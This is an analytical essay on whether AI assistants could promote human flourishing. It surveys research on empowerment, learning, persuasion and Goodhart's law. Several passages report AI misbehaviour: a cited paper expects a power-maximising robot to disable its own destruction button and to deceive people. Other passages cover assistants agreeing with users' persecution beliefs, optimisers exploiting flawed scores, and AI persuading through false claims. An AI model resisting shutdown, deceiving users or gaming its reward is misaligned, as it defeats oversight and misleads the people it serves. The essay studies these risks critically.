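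Du and colleagues also tested the idea on real people, who had to land a simulated spacecraft with the assistant's help. Calculating empowerment was too slow for this, so they used the variance of the states the craft might reach instead. The assistant learned to keep the craft stable, and more landings succeeded.

Any theory that values power needs to distinguish between getting a person what she wants and leaving her able to choose for herself. Suppose a person wants to reach the other end of a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot can clear a path or pick her up and carry her. Both get her to the other end, but only clearing the path leaves her able to decide where to go. A robot that cared only about satisfying her present desire would have no reason to prefer clearing the path, unless she minded being carried.

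### An assistant that knows when to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea in a setting closer to ordinary life than grids, using language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often begin well but then write a long block of code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants, and she has to find and fix the mistake.

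Their method uses predictability. If anyone could guess what a programmer will type next, her typing it has little influence on how the program turns out, so her empowerment at that moment is low. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop when she reaches a real decision. To train it, Ellis and colleagues took existing programs, cut them off at random points, and used a language model to judge how likely each continuation was. They trained the assistant on the longest continuation for which

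−log(probability of the continuation, given the text so far) < η,

where η is a threshold they chose. A higher threshold makes for longer suggestions. Nobody has to rate the suggestions or say what the program is for.

They first tested this on 554 competition problems, with another language model acting as the programmer. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with one trained in a more standard way on the same data. They then recruited 18 people, who worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes and with each of two assistants for 15 minutes. One was the trained assistant, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to short suggestions.

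Of the 18 participants, 78% said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other assistant's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted (9.56 per suggestion, compared with 12.91). It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. More participants found its suggestions relevant, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

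This is decent evidence that people like an assistant that stops early, but weaker evidence that the assistant gave them more power. Participants still rejected more than nine suggestions in ten, and the study used only two programming problems. Predictability is also an imperfect measure of empowerment. Ellis and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, the unpredictability of the programmer's next action sets an upper limit on its influence, and they describe their estimate of that unpredictability as rough. Predictable words must therefore have little influence, but unpredictable ones may have little too, as when she is choosing how to word a comment that the computer will ignore.

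Ellis and colleagues use a variant called effective empowerment, which depends on how a person actually behaves rather than how she could behave. This makes it easier to estimate, but *Active Inference* (2026) points out that a simulated agent that loves cheese would always score zero on a measure of this kind, presumably because it always does the same thing. Likewise, if Heathwood's carpenter never misses softball on a Saturday, he would have no effective empowerment on Saturday afternoons, although he is free to stay at home. An agent that tried to raise his score might make him less reliable. The 2005 definition avoids this problem because it counts what he could do.

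### What happens to everyone else

The experiments so far involved one person and one assistant. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander. In their simulated five-by-five grids, a user and a bystander each tried to reach goals that kept moving, while an assistant moved boxes to help the user. They trained some assistants to increase the user's effective empowerment and others to infer and serve the user's goal, but neither kind took the bystander into account.

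Yang and colleagues then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
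| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two kinds of training is small in the first two rows and may be due to chance, but in the last two it is too large to be chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant serving a particular goal treats the bystander as interference, so it freezes him whenever it can. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment calculates it assuming the bystander will wander about, and has less reason to freeze him.

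Even at their best, though, the empowerment assistants did harm in more than a quarter of the layouts. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and, since it couldn't pull them back, stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's and maximise the total. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts in which an assistant maximising only the user's empowerment had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. They gave the two people equal weight, and acknowledge that the measure provides no basis for deciding who should have priority.

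These are tiny worlds, and an assistant moving boxes at random is a debatable baseline, since real people can usually choose to have no assistant. But the experiment bears on whether the ideal's power includes power over other people. The empowerment formula doesn't distinguish power over people from power over things. Giving Joan remote control of Ted's front door would raise her empowerment, as would giving her control of her own thermostat. Someone who thinks that control over Ted brings her no closer to perfection has to add a separate rule to exclude it.

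### Power to get what one might want

Plain empowerment also counts influence over things nobody cares about. Suppose an agent can give Ted one of two remote controls for his television. The first sets the menu to any of 16 background colours, which gives him 4 bits of empowerment. The second selects any of four channels, which gives him 2 bits. An agent that maximised his empowerment would give him the first one.

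Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that such mistakes can be arbitrarily large. They also show that another natural measure fails, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from watching what happens. This measure seems natural because someone with no control over the things she cares about would reveal nothing. Suppose somebody has secretly rewired Ted's channel buttons so that each one brings up a channel he didn't ask for. An observer who knew about the wiring could work out from the screen exactly which channel Ted wanted, even though Ted would never get to watch it.

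Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that a guarantee has to start from whether people attain their goals. They show that someone who could attain many different goals must also have a good deal of influence through her actions, but that the reverse doesn't hold. In randomly generated environments, the measures tended to rise and fall together, but they gave the same state the highest score only about half the time.

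The measure of attainment that they discuss comes from earlier work. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, begin with a set of goals that a person might have. For each goal, the agent estimates the probability V that she would reach it if she tried, given her own limitations and how others behave. Her power is then

W = log₂(V₁^ζ + V₂^ζ + …),

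where ζ, usually set at 2, rewards reliability. A woman who can be certain of reaching any one of four goals has log₂ 4, or 2 bits, as on the older measure. If she has only an even chance of reaching whichever of the four she tries for, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and she has 0 bits.

They tested this in one small simulated world, where a locked door separated a person from most of the places she might want to go. The robot didn't know where she was heading, but in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of her way. This is encouraging, though there was little else useful for a robot to learn in that world.

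In a later, theoretical paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a similar measure from a list of axioms. Their inspiration is Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be. The new measure also gives less credit for goals that take longer to reach.

They argue that an agent using the new measure would act differently from one using plain empowerment. It wouldn't give people too many options, for example, because people choose badly from long lists. Suppose a diner picks the dish she really wants from a menu of k dishes with probability e²/(e² + k − 1), which is about 60% for six dishes and 28% for twenty. With ζ at 2, six dishes give her about 1.09 bits of power and twenty give her only 0.65. Plain empowerment is much higher with twenty dishes (4.32 bits) than with six (2.58 bits),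 because it doesn't account for her mistakes. For similar reasons, a robot using the new measure would sometimes ask people to confirm their commands. In one of their examples, where people make mistakes 10% of the time, the robot asks once and then obeys.

Heitzig and Potham also include everyone the robot affects, and give the most weight to those with the least power. In their 2025 version, no gain to a single other person who already has at least that much choice can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. This would protect the bystander in the grid better than adding up the scores.

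Heitzig and Potham also expect some less attractive consequences. The robot would usually disable a button for destroying it, since its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also deceive people about how others will behave, if that helped them to coordinate. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this deception is undesirable, because it would happen only when it increased human power overall. On an idealised standard it clearly has a drawback, since the people deceived would have more power but less knowledge.

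None of these measures requires well-being to be closeness to an ideal. Heitzig and Potham say that the ability to pursue diverse goals is essential for well-being, which is compatible with almost any theory of well-being. Their measure fits best with a preference-based theory, because it counts the ability to reach a goal just because someone might have that goal. Under one of their axioms, a person's power depends on how many goals they can attain and how reliably, but not on which goals those are. Being able to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns therefore adds as much to the mathematician's power as being able to prove a theorem.

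An idealised-standard theorist could replace the simple sum with a weighted one, in which proving theorems counts for more. If Mawson is right that an ability is a power only when it is good to have, some goals should get no weight. The mathematics would work just as well, but someone would have to supply the weights and decide how finely to divide the goals. For example, a person who can cook thirty dishes could be counted as having one goal or thirty.

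### What people know without help

Empowerment already reflects some of a person's knowledge. The simulated agent in *Active Inference* has 1 bit of empowerment while it doesn't know what some of its actions will lead to. After it visits a cue that reveals this, it can predict a different result for each of three actions, and its empowerment rises to about 1.58 bits. But empowerment counts knowledge only where it gives someone more control. If Joan learns probability theory and never uses it, her empowerment stays the same, even though she has come closer to perfection by an idealised standard. Knowledge therefore needs its own measure.

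A test is the obvious measure, but an AI system's help can improve Joan's work without improving Joan herself. If she submits perfect statistics homework that an assistant wrote, it isn't evidence that she knows any statistics. A proper trial has to take the assistant away before testing the people who used it, then compare their results with those of people who never had it.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers, and some with neither. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised grades by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, however, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those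 who had practised with neither, and students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those who had practised with neither. An agent that judged its success by practice grades would have concluded that both versions were teaching students a great deal.

Other trials suggest that the design of the assistant matters more than whether people use one. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues found that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a class on the same material. But they tested the students soon afterwards, and these students may be unusually good at teaching themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about it, and those without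 one averaged 67%.

The programmers in Ellis and colleagues' study worked alone first and then with the assistants, and didn't work alone again afterwards. So we can't tell from the study whether people also learn more from an assistant that leaves them the important decisions. They plausibly would, because they would practise the difficult parts, but beginners may also learn a good deal from typing out the predictable parts.

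Someone has to choose the questions for any test. A person following Hurka's ranking of beliefs would prefer questions about general principles to questions about grains of sand. Good teachers already set exams roughly this way, but a statistics exam doesn't measure whether Joan understands her uncle.

It is also unclear whether losing a skill matters when a machine can replace it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) don't regard people as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation, since these people can still see the world accurately and act on their values. Someone who defines well-being as closeness to an ideal should say that these people have lost something, because a being who knew everything would know how to navigate by the stars. Most people would probably agree with Sharma and colleagues about navigation,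 but they might be less sure if the lost skill were reading a long book or doing arithmetic.

Sharma and colleagues studied a more worrying possibility, that assistants leave people with false beliefs. They used a privacy-protecting automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation might distort a user's picture of reality, lead her to make value judgments that weren't really hers, or lead her to act against her values. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, the assistant emphatically agreed with users that others were persecuting them.

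That is a small proportion, but a very large number of people use such assistants. It also measures only potential harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users went on to believe. They did find some cases where people seemed to have acted on conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so a system that took approval as a sign that it had informed people would sometimes learn to misinform them.

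### What could count as evidence of goodness

An agent running on Joan's phone could collect some evidence about whether visiting Ted makes her a better person. It might record how long she stays, how often she raises her voice, and whether she goes back after a bad evening. With access to more of her life, it could check whether she keeps promises, returns money that isn't hers, and is polite to people who can't do anything for her. Her friends and colleagues could also rate her, and they would notice things a phone can't record.

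Each of these is easy to misread. If Joan stops shouting because Ted has threatened to change his will, she has become more careful, not kinder. If she shouts less because Ted has a new hearing aid, her character hasn't changed. A rich man with no dependants can easily give more to charity than Frank, who has given up most of what he enjoyed to look after Dennis. To judge goodness from behaviour, an agent would have to know people's motives and what they sacrificed to act as they did.

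Asking people directly is easier. Tyler VanderWeele's widely used questionnaire on flourishing has a section on character, in which people rate from 0 to 10 how true it is that they always act to promote good, and that they can give up some happiness now for more later. The callous surgeon might give himself ten for both. His second score might be accurate, since giving up happiness now for more later seems closer to prudence than to goodness. People who have thought hard about their faults may well rate themselves lower than people who haven't noticed any.

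A test of moral reasoning would at least be harder to pass by boasting, and developers already give such tests to AI systems. But someone can reason well about honesty and still lie, and the scores depend on whose morality the examiners accept. Laukkonen and colleagues note that norms collected from crowds may carry the crowd's biases and don't transfer easily between cultures. They would also like to filter training data with tools that distinguish moral depth from politeness, but that distinction is hard to automate.

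Sharma and colleagues avoid the problem by asking whether a person's value judgments are authentic, that is, really her own. They think each person has to discover her values for herself, and that an AI system which substitutes its own judgment risks disempowering her, even if it intends to help. This is close to Tiberius's view that well-being depends on what a person values. But authenticity doesn't measure goodness, because the surgeon's callous judgments are authentic if he has always thought that other people's feelings are unimportant.

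Better sensors alone would not produce an accepted measure. People disagree about what goodness is, its outward signs have other explanations, and an agent that looked more closely would have to spy more on the people it was trying to improve.

### Measuring support for flourishing as a whole

Other researchers start from a broad idea of a life that is going well. Laukkonen and colleagues define "positive alignment" as developing AI systems that remain safe and cooperative while supporting the flourishing of people and the natural world. They compare an assistant that only avoids harm to a doctor who prevents disease but never promotes health. They want the support to be "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored". "Polycentric" means that many institutions and communities would oversee the systems, instead of one company deciding for everybody.

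Their proposal doesn't clearly support an idealised standard, although they say that current safety work provides a floor without a ceiling. They explicitly deny that AI systems should impose any particular ideal of the good life, and they warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise. They hope that the goods recognised by different theories will reinforce one another. On their account, virtues help people to achieve meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. That often happens, though Angela and Frank are somewhat less happy because of their virtues.

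Laukkonen and colleagues give a helpful account of when an agent may push someone towards a better life. An assistant that holds a user to her long-term goals is guiding her with her consent if she asked it to, even when it refuses something she wants at the moment, but it is imposing the goals if the developer chose them. So an agent could help Joan become more patient if she had asked it to. It would not need a general measure of goodness, because Joan could say what she meant by patience and whether she was making progress.

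They report that benchmarks for positive outcomes are only beginning to appear, and cite *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), by Hilliard and colleagues, as an early example. The researchers asked 28 language models 1,229 questions covering seven areas: character and virtue, close relationships, happiness and life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, mental and physical health, financial stability, and faith and spirituality. Other language models, acting as specialised judges, marked the open-ended answers. The best model scored 72 out of 100, and models tended to do worst on faith, character and meaning.

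The benchmark combines the areas with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores much as multiplying scores for power, knowledge and goodness would. A model that scored 81 in one area and 25 in another would get a combined 45, while an ordinary average would give it 53. The areas form an objective list that includes happiness. An atheist might reasonably ask why an assistant should lose marks for neglecting his spiritual life, and nothing in the benchmark justifies the deduction.

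It also tests models rather than the people who use them, so a high score shows at most that the advice was good. A user may read an excellent answer about how to repair a friendship, agree with it and never call her friend. To find out whether assistants help people flourish, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who did not use one.

Developers describe their aims for users in similarly broad terms. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, while avoiding paternalism. Anthropic treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can just write it.

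This test resembles an ideal-advisor theory, since it appeals to what people would want if they thought about it. Its results for Joan are sensible. If she wants to understand statistics, she would presumably not endorse an assistant that did all her homework, but she might be glad to let it fill in her tax return for the rest of her life. An idealised standard would count the tax return as a missed opportunity to learn too. Elsewhere the constitution draws on common human wisdom about being good for somebody, for example that flattery is harmful and that encouraging real connections is a form of care. Those judgments look more like entries on an objective list. The document doesn't say that people are better off the closer they come to perfection.

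OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Its 2025 editions said that an assistant exists to help users, not flatter them, and should not steer them in pursuit of its own agenda. These rules mostly limit how an assistant may influence people, and hedonists, preference theorists and list theorists could all accept them.

Writing such aims down is easier than training a model on them. Developers often use people's preferences between answers to train a second model, called a preference model, that scores new answers. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This model sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

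## Recognising when the target fails and limiting its use

A preference model that sometimes favours disempowering answers illustrates Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control, which is popularly restated as a measure ceasing to be a good measure when it becomes a target. An agent that promotes closeness to an ideal has this problem because nobody can observe closeness directly, so the agent has to target a measure of it. But better measurement wouldn't stop the agent from overriding people's wishes, altering people to fit the ideal, or pursuing the wrong ideal.

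### When the score rises and the life doesn't

Part of Goodhart's law is simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans for Joan's next year, whose true values follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. The agent sees only estimates, each with an independent error of the same spread, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the plan with the highest estimate appears to be 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6 units, better than average. Since value and error contribute equally to the spread, half of this apparent advantage is error, and the plan is really only about 2.3 units better than average.

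Each estimate was unbiased on its own, but by picking the highest one, the agent selected partly for overestimation. Joan still gains, but a noisier measure would help her less. If the errors had three times the variance, the winning plan would look 6.5 units better than average but actually be 1.6 units better.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a more general result for normal distributions. If the true value has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, then the expected true value of options scoring above a high threshold m is close to

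(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m.

When c is zero, the fraction falls towards one half as the error's variability approaches that of the true value, as in Joan's case. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this version of Goodhart's law benign because the true value keeps rising with the score.

Heavy-tailed errors, which are usually small but occasionally enormous, are more dangerous. Suppose one of the 1,000 plans has Joan memorise the best answers to the agent's kindness questionnaire, inflating the plan's score by 20 units. The agent will almost certainly choose that plan. If its true value is average, the whole gain of 2.3 units is lost. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large errors tend to occur where the true value is small. Pushing the score higher then drives the expected true value down to its minimum.

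A measure can seem reliable in ordinary use and still give its highest score to the worst option. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question. A system normally gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed score rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the system's normal answers, score and quality have a correlation of about 0.88, and a tester who read twenty answers would probably never see the third one. But a system that maximised the score would give the third answer every time, and average quality would drop from 0.74 to 0.4.

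*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment. A learned judge chose the answer it rated highest from as many as 2,048 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, its rating of the chosen answer kept rising, but the true score peaked at about 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.10 by 2,048. When the choice was made by a verifier that tested answers by executing them, the true score rose steadily to 0.83. Such a verifier is little help with Joan, because nobody can try out every plan for her life and compare how kind each one makes her.

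*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on language models for legal reasoning, proposes two warning signs. One is the correlation between the score and the true reward over a recent period, which should stay near 1. The other compares how much each has grown. Suppose each point of real improvement at first came with one point of score. If the score has since risen by 3 and the true reward by 0.5, the other 2.5 points of the score's rise are unexplained.

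Detecting either sign requires some access to the truth, at least for a sample. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a system against human judgments that developers have kept out of its training. For Joan, the agent's developers could ask Ted and her colleagues about her every few months, without rewarding the agent for their answers. A falling correlation is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, the correlation among the highest-scoring options falls to zero while the true value keeps rising.

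The simplest remedy is to search less hard. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes choosing at random from options that people already have reason to trust. If Joan's 1,000 plans are all fairly ordinary, the agent could pick at random from the 100 with the highest scores. If the errors are normally distributed, this lowers the expected true value from 2.3 units to about 1.2. But if one plan is a disaster with an inflated score, the agent has at most a 1% chance of choosing it.

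It is hard to know how much searching is too much. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. In the experiment with 2,048 candidates, the peak was visible only because the true scores were available. Maier and colleagues also think that the harmful kind of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default. This claim is harder to establish because it depends on how the errors are distributed and how they relate to the goal. But an agent that doesn't know these things has good reason to stop early.

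### Whose view of a good life

An agent with a perfect measure of closeness to the ideal could still be wrong to use it on people who reject that ideal. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers several things AI could serve, including people's instructions, preferences and well-being. He sees real advantages in well-being, since an agent that looked after people's interests wouldn't help them harm themselves, and he thinks most people agree on core elements of well-being such as health and social relationships. But an action can be in a person's interest without anyone being entitled to take it.

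Gabriel argues that the main task is to find principles that people who disagree about morality could accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He thinks no theory now available is likely to contain the whole truth. Even if one did, reasonable people would go on disagreeing about how to live, as John Rawls pointed out, and the theory's supporters couldn't convince everyone by evidence and argument. Building the theory into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who don't accept it, and could lead to domination.

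He suggests looking for principles, such as human rights, that different traditions already share; asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society; or combining people's views through voting and discussion. An idealised standard would probably do badly on all three. Someone who didn't know whether she would turn out to be a chemist or Heathwood's carpenter is unlikely to want an agent to push everyone towards chemistry, but she might well accept one that protected people's health and ability to choose.

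Perfectionists can reply that any assistance presupposes some view of the good. If a student asks for help with her homework, an assistant can explain the method or write out the answer, and either choice reflects a view of what is worth having. Laukkonen and colleagues make a similar point about safety rules. Refusing to help build a bomb reflects a moral judgment that few people dispute, but helping to run a factory farm more efficiently reflects one too. A system's developers may not notice this second judgment because they think of their rules as safety rules.

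The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) describes a parallel dispute about governments. Perfectionists deny that a government must be neutral between good and worthless ways of life, partly because some valuable ways of life need public support to survive. But they can accept a narrower neutrality, in which the government doesn't favour one ideal over another when there is no rational way to rank them.

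The perfectionists are right that complete neutrality is impossible, but that doesn't mean an agent may act on any view of the good, however controversial. Assuming a student would like to understand her homework is a much smaller step than assuming she ought to become more like God. The narrower neutrality also seems a sensible rule for an agent, although people will disagree about which ideals reason can rank.

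They also disagree about what it means to respect someone. The encyclopedia distinguishes respect for a person's capacity to reason from respect for the views she has reasonably reached, at least when they are part of her identity. If only the first matters, an agent may tell a monk that he is wasting his talents, as long as it gives him its real reasons. If the second matters too, the agent should perhaps not challenge his vocation, though it could still argue with him about choices that aren't part of his identity, such as which car to buy.

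Requiring consent would deal with much of Gabriel's worry without necessarily turning the theory into a preference-based one. A surgeon must get a patient's consent before operating on her heart, but the operation is good for her because it repairs her heart, whether or not she agreed. Similarly, an idealised-standard theorist can let the carpenter refuse chemistry and still say he is missing something.

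The ideal itself provides some reason to require consent. The encyclopedia notes that many of the goods perfectionists value require self-direction, so nobody can force them on another person. Locking Joan's phone until she visits Ted won't make her kind. But an agent can drill people in the periodic table against their will, or give them power they never asked for. To rule this out, the theorist needs a separate moral principle that people have authority over their own lives.

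If an agent's plan depends on concealment, it is probably paternalistic. If Joan will take the statistics course only because the agent hasn't told her about the promotion policy, she hasn't really consented to it. The agent should tell users what the ideal is, ask before pursuing it, and make it easy to stop. Laukkonen and colleagues compare a good assistant to a doctor or lawyer whose client relies on her judgment but keeps the final choice. A client can sue a lawyer, but they leave open who should be accountable if the assistant's idea of flourishing does harm.

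### Changing people to fit the ideal

Consent is weak protection against an agent that is good at changing people's minds. If the agent gets credit for Joan's goodness, it has a reason to alter her values, and if it needs her permission, it has a reason to talk her into giving it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines what an assistant should optimise when it can influence what people want. Much of the earlier research it discusses aimed to remove all incentives for such influence. An idealised-standard theorist can't easily do this, because making people better is part of the aim. Making Joan more generous while she slept would count as a success by that standard.

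AI systems can already influence people, though less drastically. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged messages with AI systems or human persuaders. In political conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes, the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent hours preparing. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to an AI system gave 21.3 pence more.

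An agent that measured goodness by donations would have concluded that a ten-minute conversation had made participants much better people. But about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision. The effect of AI on political opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

One conversation therefore doesn't seem to change anyone's character. Talking to the same persuasive assistant every day might, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the consequences may depend on how often people have such conversations. They also found that AI systems seemed to persuade people largely by making many factual claims very quickly. When they limited an AI system to human speed and message length, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people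 mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. So an agent might make someone more generous by giving her false beliefs, which would raise her goodness, at least for a while, but lower her knowledge.

An agent that changes people also changes the evidence about its performance. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) warns that feedback between an algorithm and its users might cause heavy-tailed errors, which can wipe out the gain from choosing the plan that looks best. Developers could watch for users whose values change soon after they start using the agent, or who become increasingly alike, and ask them to explain the change in their own words.

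Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, show why describing a better goal isn't enough. They imagine an AI system whose goal is to make all people flourish. It could achieve this by killing everyone, since nobody would be left who wasn't flourishing. Aliman and Kester think a system should evaluate the starting point and the action as well as the outcome, and consider how people now feel about the whole process.

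For Joan, this might mean counting a change in her values as progress only if she agreed to it beforehand, knowing how the agent would bring it about, and still endorses it after some months away from the agent. Both conditions are needed, because successful brainwashing would also produce her later endorsement, and she might agree to a change but then find that she dislikes being so patient with rude people.

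This rule would leave the callous surgeon as he is, because he would never agree to become kinder. The hospital can still protect his patients by disciplining him or taking away his authority, without claiming that this is good for him.

### Being wrong about the ideal

In the surgeon's case, the agent at least knows that kindness is better than callousness. But it may not know whether the nurse who lies awake worrying about her patients would be closer to perfection without the distress, as Anselm's view implies, or not, as Hartshorne's does. If a drug would permanently remove her distress, a doctor could know exactly what the drug would do and still not know whether it would make her life better. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and one way to handle it is to give each view a probability and compare the expected results.

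Suppose Anselm's view has a 60% chance of being right. If it is right, the drug benefits the nurse by 10 units over the rest of her life, and if not, it harms her by 10. Taking it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Suppose also that by waiting a year she would lose a tenth of the benefit but learn whether the view is right. She would then take the drug only if it was good for her, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. Waiting is better than taking the drug now only because the drug is permanent. If she could stop it and recover fully, she would do better to take it during the year and stop if Hartshorne turned out to be right, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6.

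The calculation assumes that one can compare a gain on one moral view with a loss on another, which philosophers dispute. It also assumes that the year will bring new evidence. If it doesn't, waiting only lowers the expected value from 2 to 1.8. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Deaf children who have no access to language in their early years may never fully acquire one, so an agent shouldn't wait for philosophers to agree about the ideal before helping them.

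Laukkonen and colleagues point out that individuals often misjudge what will make them better off and that cultures revise their values. If millions of people use an agent with the same mistaken ideal, the mistake may be harder to notice than one person's, because fewer people will be living differently. The agent's scores won't help detect it either, since they will rise as people get closer to the ideal. Better evidence would be that people who have come closest to the ideal regret it, or that their old friends find them colder. In the meantime, an agent can favour steps that people can undo and steps that many different ideals recommend, such as learning first aid.

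### Four roles for the standard

These failures are most serious when an agent tries to maximise closeness to the ideal. The agent could instead use the ideal to rank options the person already accepts, to decide when to warn her, or to provide terms for its advice.

| Role of the ideal | Misleading scores | Paternalism | Changing people to fit | Mistaken ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity to maximise | Serious risk | Serious risk | Serious risk | Serious risk |
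| Ranking of accepted options | Smaller risk | Mostly avoided | Serious risk if the agent influences what people accept | Smaller risk |
| Ground for warnings | Smaller risk | Mostly avoided | Smaller risk | Smaller risk |
| Vocabulary for advice | Mostly avoided | Mostly avoided | Smaller risk | Smaller risk |

If Joan says she would be happy with any of three plans, the agent can tell her which one it thinks would bring her closest to the ideal, and she can ignore it. Choosing from three plans inflates the top score much less than choosing from 1,000, but it also gives up most of the benefit. With the same normal errors, the best-looking of three plans appears 1.2 units better than average and is actually about 0.6 units better. The agent might also regain control by persuading Joan to accept the plans it prefers, so someone else should help her draw up the list.

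An agent that only gives warnings needs even less precision. It might speak up if Joan was about to sign away control of her savings or join a group that forbids its members to read the news. A large loss of power or knowledge is easier to recognise than the better of two decent ways to spend an evening. Some warnings will be wrong. The agent would probably have warned Frank not to take in Dennis, since Frank would have to give up most of his activities, but Frank could have heard the warning and taken Dennis in anyway.

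An agent could use the ideal as a vocabulary, without calculating a score. It might ask Joan whether she would most like to understand more, be able to do more or treat people better, and then help with whatever she chooses. This could still influence her, because someone who has to answer questions about her goodness every evening may start to see her life in those terms. The approach also doesn't work for a baby with an ear infection, who can't answer questions.

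Maximising the target can produce good plans that nobody would have thought of, but those are the plans people are least able to check for errors. For a capable agent, the safest uses of the target seem to be warnings and advice. Using it to rank options is reasonable when the stakes are low and the person can change her mind.

### A checklist for proposed specifications

Anyone judging a proposal to build such a standard into an agent could ask these questions:

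1. What does the ideal contain, and how does the agent weigh one part against another? In particular, would it give more power to someone who uses power badly?
2. What will the agent actually measure, and who will compare a sample of the results with independent judgments?
3. How many options may it search, and when does it have to stop?
4. Would the plan still work if the person knew everything about it?
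5. Can she refuse, or stop later, without losing help that she depends on?
6. How may the agent try to change her values, and must she agree first?
7. Which steps are irreversible, and would people with quite different ideals also recommend them?
8. How does it affect other people, and who is accountable if it harms someone?

The agent shouldn't maximise closeness to the ideal if its designers can't say what would make it stop searching. The designers could still let it warn Joan about the group that forbids its members to read the news.
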